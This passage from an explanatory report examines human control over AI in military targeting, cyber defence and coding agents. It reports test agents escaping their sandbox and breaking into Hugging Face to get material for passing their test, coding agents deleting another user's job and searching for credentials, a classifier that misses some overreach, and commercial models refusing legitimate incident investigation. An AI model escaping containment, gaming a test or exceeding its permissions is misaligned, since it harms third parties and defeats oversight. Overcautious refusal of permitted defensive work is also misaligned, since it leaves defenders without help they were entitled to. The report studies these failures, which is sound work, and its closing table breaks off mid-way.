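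American law is also fairly general. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal money for using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. For other weapons, the Pentagon relies mainly on its directive 3000.09. Patriot has operated for about twenty years under a similar requirement of "positive human control." Hawley wrote that nobody had clearly defined this requirement and that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station."

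Countries also have no easy way to check each other's promises. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether software will wait for a person's approval. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

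Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear commitment of 2024. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," a phrase that does not mention weapons.

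## Choosing military targets with AI in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran, the attacker largely set the pace, so any shortage of time to check targets was mostly its own choice. A Patriot crew must decide before the incoming missile arrives, but an army planning air strikes mostly decides when to begin and how many targets to hit in a day. The buildings on its list will still be there next week, though people and missile launchers can move, and an enemy can use a pause to hide them.

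### From data to a target list

Targeting software reduces large amounts of data to a short list of targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, describes the main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. It also relies on existing records, such as a database entry that identifies a compound as a naval base. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them.

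People are involved at three points. Analysts check a proposed target against the intelligence behind it, a commander approves the strike, and other analysts assess the result afterwards. The commander depends heavily on the first check, because someone who sees only coordinates, a description and a priority can judge whether a naval base is worth striking, but not whether the building is a naval base. Confirming that requires time to examine the raw intelligence. An approval counts as having a human in the loop even if nobody has examined it.

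### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender, which picked out people rather than buildings as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, the software marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. It listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians and their homes for possible air strikes, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

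The officers said that they had approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw data. One source in the investigation called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

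If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the error only when the software had marked a woman. The check would miss a man whom the software had confused with someone else, or who merely knew a militant.

The Israeli army replied that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's reporting, states that the army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before a strike.

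The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a list can be advisory under the army's rules even if an officer with 20 seconds to review a name treats it as settled. The army has not published records of how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a name, which would show which description fits better. The officers' account is first-hand, and the six had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless. But the 20-second figure comes from one source, and the many later articles that repeat it all rely on the same investigation.

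*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", proposed a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Abraham's *'Lavender'* identifies the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Two years before the war began, then, at least one senior officer regarded the time people spend approving targets as a defect to engineer away.

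### A thousand targets in a day

Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven, said in an interview on the Carnegie Endowment website that the programme's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, started with computer vision, software that recognises objects in camera footage. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had become a general system for intelligence and command. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

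According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book for the claim that the programme has since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

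Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and prioritise the first thousand targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. In the second account, the officers have a larger role in choosing targets, if they have enough time to carry it out.

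If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check one target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Finishing in a day would require about 63 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, the figure from Gaza, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

Half an hour per target may be too little. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the military relied on the software for work that used to take analysts hours. At four hours per target, a day's list would need 167 reviewers working at once, or 500 in shifts. A single office could not easily supply that many people, but the number is small for the American military. The planners also knew they might go to war and could have started reviewing any fixed sites early. Ten analysts working eight-hour days could have spent half an hour on each of a thousand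 buildings in a little over six days.

The same holds for Lavender's list. Spending half an hour on each of its 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which a team with 26 reviewers on duty at all hours could finish in a month. Confirming that a man belongs to a militia may well take longer than confirming what a building is, and the list would have changed in the meantime. The volume mechanism (AI produces more than people can check, so they check less or use AI to do it) was present in both campaigns, but careful review was still possible with enough labor. The mechanism would be much harder to avoid if software found 5,000 new targets a day during the fighting. Half-hour checks would then require 104 reviewers on duty at all hours, and they could not get ahead by checking targets in the weeks before the fighting.

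The United States also had too few people to check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a moribund career field. It had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder. The decline therefore started before Maven could have caused it, much as the Army's choice of training had weakened Patriot crews. Still, it left fewer people able to question what Maven proposed.

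### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, among other places. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Just Security, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has not formally accepted this finding, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

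The main source of the error, outdated American data about the site, is well established. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed from satellite images that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, but American databases continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Military Times cites sources who told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the strike coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

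At least two warnings failed to stop the strike. An analyst flagged the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, according to The Decoder's account of the Los Angeles Times report. The databases also carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Two sources gave the reason as "expediency." The claim about the commanders rests on anonymous sources, so it is less certain than the age of the data.

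AI's part in the strike is still disputed. In March, former military officials and others told the news site Semafor that people, not an algorithm, were to blame (Newser, *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review who listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and stale imagery (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Erfan's summary of the same investigation adds staffing cuts.

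Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still have been at fault. In a system where people approve every strike, they will also have approved any strike based on a bad recommendation.

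It is unclear whether anyone would have caught the error without Maven. The bad record was years older than the campaign, and a large staff working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. American forces have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. But a staff that could handle only a few hundred targets would have had to decide which ones to strike, and might have looked at a recent image while deciding. With a list of a thousand, they had less occasion to look. Most likely, people created the error and the speed of the software made it easier to act on it without checking. Outsiders cannot tell how much easier until the Pentagon publishes its review.

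Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." He said AI that merely copies current military tasks can make such errors happen faster. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

That check stalled after Minab. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Within a week it had finished the first two, which determine whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. The third is a full review of imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it by early July, though an American official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced it. The investigators submitted their findings in April, but Central Command restricted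 access to their interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. The Pentagon had still not released the report in late November.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

People did catch another error from the same war. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

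American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Military planes were in the air and the boarding was not far off when officials found the mistake, as Keating relates from the CNN report. They called off the boarding. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war," according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment. Who noticed the mistake, and how, is not publicly known.

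The chatbot, which had no authority over any ship or aircraft, gave one analyst a wrong answer. The analyst put it into a report, which reached people who had no reason to think it was a chatbot's guess. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Everyone further up had the authority to stop the operation, and a ship moves slowly enough to leave time for questions. But they had no second source like the ground radars that Stanislav Petrov could call in 1983.

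This error probably surfaced because boarding a Chinese ship was a single, obviously dangerous decision that many people had reason to check, whereas the building in Minab was one of a thousand entries. If so, human review works best when an operation is rare and alarming, and AI targeting makes strikes more frequent.

### The case for speed

Military leaders have a serious argument for moving fast. An enemy who sees the first strike will scatter his forces, and a mobile launcher that a satellite finds at noon may be gone by one o'clock. Cooper said in March that AI helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that commanders also insist the software supports the steps from finding a target to striking it but does not control them. They fear that China and Russia will have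 fewer scruples, and that an army that insists on slow review will lose to one that does not.

Iran is a poor test of the argument about rivals because it could not match the American pace. But the campaign showed that hitting targets quickly is not the same as winning. By July, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted," according to Axios's sources, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He also called the time that operators have to review a target "exceedingly small." The case for speed is strongest for moving targets and hardly applies to a building that had been in the database for years.

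The Pentagon has applied the same reasoning to buying AI. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the military to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. According to The Decoder, the policy treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned models, which do not reliably do what people intend. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," which gives it long-term status and should secure its funding.

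A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, again called for new models within a month. It also made assurance (ensuring AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

They do not oppose military AI, and they think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to test what it now adopts so fast. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so one round of testing could remain valid for years, while a language model does many tasks and keeps changing. If nobody has identified a model's failures, operators may trust its fluent recommendations too much. Or bad surprises may lead them to distrust it and work around it, which defeats the purpose of adopting it quickly. The department also missed its own July deadline for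 demonstrating its priority AI projects.

The US military also has more AI models to choose from. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits it sets on Claude's use, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists the companies, which include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The military now depends less on any one supplier and could drop a model that performed badly, but it would have to learn the weaknesses of each new model.

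On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning concerns Maven, which already meets the usual demand for a human decision because it recommends a target and waits for a person. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 deals instead with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

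### Software that re-checks its own intelligence

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more information from public sources and tightened its review of planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

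Most of this uses more AI to address problems in an AI-assisted process, but it could still help people a great deal. Suppose that 10 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that the software flags 50 doubtful ones, including 8 of the 10. Spending half an hour on each flagged target takes 25 hours, which three or four analysts can manage in a day, instead of 500 hours for the full list. This would give them time to judge the doubtful targets carefully. But two wrong targets would remain among the 950 that nobody examines. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to overlook problems that the system has not flagged.

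The number of errors the software misses depends on which sources it uses. A second check against the same old database will identify the same naval base. Public maps and recent images are more independent, and in Minab they would have contradicted the official record. The new open-source material may therefore help more than a better model would.

A flag also has to be able to stop a strike. The databases already held warnings before 28 February, and commanders went ahead. A plain rule could have done more, such as one that bars strikes on any fixed site whose last verification is too old until a named analyst renews it. Such a rule needs no AI and would resemble the limit that Knight Capital never connected to its order system. Commanders would presumably dislike it because it would slow the opening of a war. The tightened procedures may come close to this, but it is not clear from the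 public accounts whether a commander in a hurry can still override them.

Hudson also points out that the Pentagon, unlike stock exchanges with their trading halts, has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after a strike does grave harm to civilians. The strikes in Iran continued during the inquiry into Minab. A full halt would have given Iran time to recover, so it may be too much to ask of an army at war. A halt only on targets from the same database, or with records of the same age, would have disrupted the campaign far less.

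In July, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. His letter requested answers by 14 August (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Better software is only part of the solution, because Maven can flag a wrong entry in the military's official databases but cannot correct it by itself. Someone has to make the correction, in a field where Shanahan could barely fill the jobs in 2017.

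## Cyber attack and defence at machine speed

People who defend computer networks, like Patriot crews, face an opponent who chooses when to attack. They also have more problems than their staff can check, as the analysts using Maven did. Both pressures grew in 2026, when AI models became good enough to find flaws in widely used software and to break into systems with little human help.

Most break-ins follow a similar course. The attacker gets into one machine through a flaw in a program or with a stolen password, looks for passwords and digital keys that give access to other machines, spreads, and then copies data or does damage. Before any attack, the supplier of a flawed program can write a repair, called a patch, and each organisation that uses the program decides when to install the patch. During an attack, monitoring software raises alerts, an analyst judges which are real, and someone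 decides whether to disconnect the affected machines. Security software has long blocked known malicious programs without human approval, but people have mostly kept the decisions that could interrupt the business, such as installing a patch that might break something or taking a working system offline.

### Exploiting a flaw and patching it

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using a flaw an average of one week before its patch came out. The figure covers only flaws that attackers did use, and a few that spies exploited secretly for months can lower the mean considerably. Still, faster patching cannot prevent attacks that take place before a patch exists.

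Defenders are much slower. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a large yearly study of break-ins, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws in it, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The data end in October 2025, CPO Magazine points out, so the models of 2026 cannot explain the decline. The number of critical flaws organisations had to patch had risen by half, and their staff were already falling behind.

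When CISA (2026) announced a new directive on 10 June, it warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. The directive ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, a federal agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. That check is sensible given the figure of minus seven days, which means attacks can begin before a patch is released. Agencies may leave most flaws, which are lower-risk, for later so that they can fix the few riskiest ones quickly. Officials can read and apply the directive without AI, as they can the rules for trading halts on stock exchanges.

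The timing of attacks inside a network is harder to establish. According to Endigest's summary of their report, Mandiant's investigators found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. They also found that the gap between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over to demand a ransom had shrunk from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. That gap measures a hand-off between criminals, not how fast an intruder spreads from one machine to the next. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, provides an unusually exact record of that spread.

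### More flaws than maintainers can repair

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that progress used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them.

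Fixing a flaw after it is discovered is slow because the work passes between strangers. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately to the program's maintainers, who in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) are often volunteers. The maintainers have to write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing, and then every user has to install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, according to the company's public record as quoted by Openwall (2026). Anthropic estimated that 530 of the reported flaws were high or critical and that maintainers had patched 75 of these, according to longform.social. Only about 22 of the more than a thousand lesser flaws had therefore been patched, so maintainers were apparently fixing the worst ones first. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because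 they needed more time to design patches. They were also receiving large numbers of poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

Five months into the project, the record listed some 26,000 findings, of which 202 were fixed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, calculates this as 0.8 percent. That figure is correct but understates how well the maintainers responded, because about nine-tenths of the findings had never reached them. They had fixed about 9 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. The largest backlog was of findings waiting for a person to check them before they were reported.

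The size of the backlog is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that only 1,726 of the candidates had passed validation by late May, and 1,094 of those were confirmed as serious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust figures whose details it will not release, and he rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He may be right about both, but neither point helps the maintainers, whose queue will grow faster if several models can find flaws this quickly.

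AI can also write the repairs. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a two-year contest for automated repair systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In 2026, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Resilient Cyber, which attributes the speed to the companies fixing their own code and not having to go through disclosure. Writing the patch is no longer the slow part, but a maintainer with hundreds of reports still has to decide which reports and patches to believe. That volume alone is an obvious reason to let AI do the first sorting.

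Defenders who use AI to find flaws also add to the pressure for speed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that once a patch is out, attackers can study it to learn what it fixed and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Every flaw that a defender's AI finds therefore leads to a patch that an attacker's AI can use to find the same flaw, so users have to install it sooner. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave". This loop could end, unlike the race between trading firms, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and each is gone once everyone has patched it. The wave should pass if programmers do not add new flaws as fast as AI finds the old ones.

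### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, but an agent that fails can try something else at once. On Saturday 11 July the agents took 7,677 actions, more than five a minute. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to controlling machines across several of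 its clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later reconstruction, says that several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack but nothing raised their priority or connected them in time. The first disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

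The AI sorted the alerts, and people then stopped the attack by disconnecting systems. AI helped most with the investigation. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions in the log would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log and reports that they did in hours what usually takes days. It describes this as matching the adversary's speed, but that is true only of reading the log, not of stopping the intruder. Its repairs afterwards included making sure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

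The investigation also showed how much the defenders had come to depend on AI. They first used commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. Reading the log by hand would have been impractical. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. This is good advice, but defenders who follow it will still be relying on AI when they have a problem with their first model.

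It is debatable how much speed was to blame. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident an ordinary failure of isolation on OpenAI's side, where supposedly separate agents could all reach one shared component with network access. On Hugging Face's side, the break-in became serious when the agents found a shared credential with far wider rights than it needed. Noze traces this to a configuration mistake made years earlier. A person could have corrected it at any time in those years, much as a second technician could have compared Knight Capital's servers. Hugging Face's conclusion recognises both speed and ordinary weaknesses as factors: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

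### Defences that act on their own

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to defensive software did more damage than most cyber attacks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends frequent small data updates to the software on its customers' computers to help it recognise new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC it sent one that made the software look for a twenty-first value where there were only twenty. The software read outside its allotted memory, which crashed the whole computer because the software runs at the core of Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, more than 100,000 a minute. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike could not repair most of the machines remotely, because a computer that crashes on starting cannot receive an update, so staff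 had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

A bug in an automatic check, rather than a wrong decision by an AI, let the file through, and CrowdStrike then sent it to everyone at once. Customers could choose to run an older version of the software itself, but not of the data updates, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to keep up with attackers. During those 78 minutes, the people responsible for the computers could not decide whether to accept the file. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers some control over when they arrive.

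Automatic retaliation would go much further than automatic defence. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told the journalist James Bamford in *Wired* about an agency programme called MonsterMind. He said it was meant to detect and block the start of a foreign cyberattack, and could also strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the counterstrike could hit someone innocent. The agency has never confirmed the programme, and his account remains the main evidence for it.

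The Hugging Face case supports his objection. The agents worked partly through a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and through another company's user account. A system that struck back at the visible source would have hit bystanders. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, eleven days after the first recorded action. The culprit turned out to be an American company running a test. A person can undo a mistaken block on traffic to their own machines the next morning, but cannot undo an attack on somebody else's. The need for speed is a weak excuse for such an attack, since retaliation does not have to arrive in seconds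 to deter anyone.

### Where defenders can afford to be slow

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that "patch faster" is not enough, and that organisations need to expose fewer systems to the internet. Isolating systems means giving up useful connections, and OpenAI's test environment shows how one shared component can defeat the isolation. But by keeping attackers from reaching a system, isolation also protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patches cannot do. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) likewise still considers effective security controls the best defence against flaws found by AI, and advises organisations to make sure they can detect and contain an intruder.

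Releasing updates in stages delays patching less than it seems to. The British NCSC recommends installing updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Installing by default may risk another outage like CrowdStrike's, but staging reduces that risk. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to one machine in a hundred and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and spared nearly all the others. An hour adds little to the median patching time of 43 days. Organisations lose most of that time to queues, scarce staff and fear of breaking something, and a small trial reduces that fear.

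The most thorough remedy is to prevent whole classes of flaw. Many serious flaws let a program read or write outside the memory it has been given, the same kind of error that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most such errors, and the NCSC also recommends CHERI, a processor design that enforces memory limits in hardware. Preventing these flaws reduces the number of patches needed and decisions made in a hurry. But replacing old software takes years, and some of the people who must do it are also working through the reports.

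Detection and containment leave less time for human decisions. Thirteen hours would have been long enough for someone on call to disconnect a few machines if the alert had reached them on the Saturday. If the next intruder needs ten minutes, a person will be too late, and software will have to disconnect the suspect machine first and leave human review until afterwards. Automating this is fairly safe as long as it affects one machine and someone can reconnect it, though a false alarm in a hospital could still do harm.

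Defenders still cannot slow down the search for flaws. Maintainers can ask Anthropic for fewer reports, as some have, but attackers with a capable model will not wait for them. Companies with their own security staff can isolate, stage and rebuild, but a volunteer who maintains a program used by thousands of companies has only his spare hours. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's reminder that AI does not remove the need for human expertise. Help from the companies that rely on his code would be more useful to the volunteer than another list of flaws.

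## AI agents that write software and the AI that checks them

Unlike network defenders, programmers who work with an AI agent have time to think, because nobody is attacking and the agent will wait as long as they like before it runs the next command. Most users made little use of that time. In 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how the checking of its coding agent passed from users to another AI.

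### Handing approval to a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It used to ask permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command, so a person had to approve each step. Asking made sense because agents sometimes went further than their users wanted, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. When one user typed "cancel my job," the agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been somebody else's. Another agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other credentials to try.

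Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate is expected. But the rate is also consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions that nearly always turn out fine. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands to the operating system, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

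On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although its published tests covered only Claude Code.

The agent can read files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. For nearly everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed command. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

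The quick pass alone would have wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, while the two passes together stopped 0.4 percent. The second pass also lets through more actions that should be stopped. The full system missed 17 percent, or about nine, of the 52 real cases of agents overstepping that Anthropic had collected. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

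When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, Claude Code stops the agent.

This fallback resembles a trading halt, since it uses a fixed count that anyone can understand to check a model whose judgement nobody can fully predict. But a dangerous action that the classifier allows doesn't add to the count. The user may also return to a session that has been running for hours with little idea what the agent was doing. Still, a question that follows three refusals is rare and a little alarming, so it will probably get more attention than one of many routine requests.

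### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

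| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
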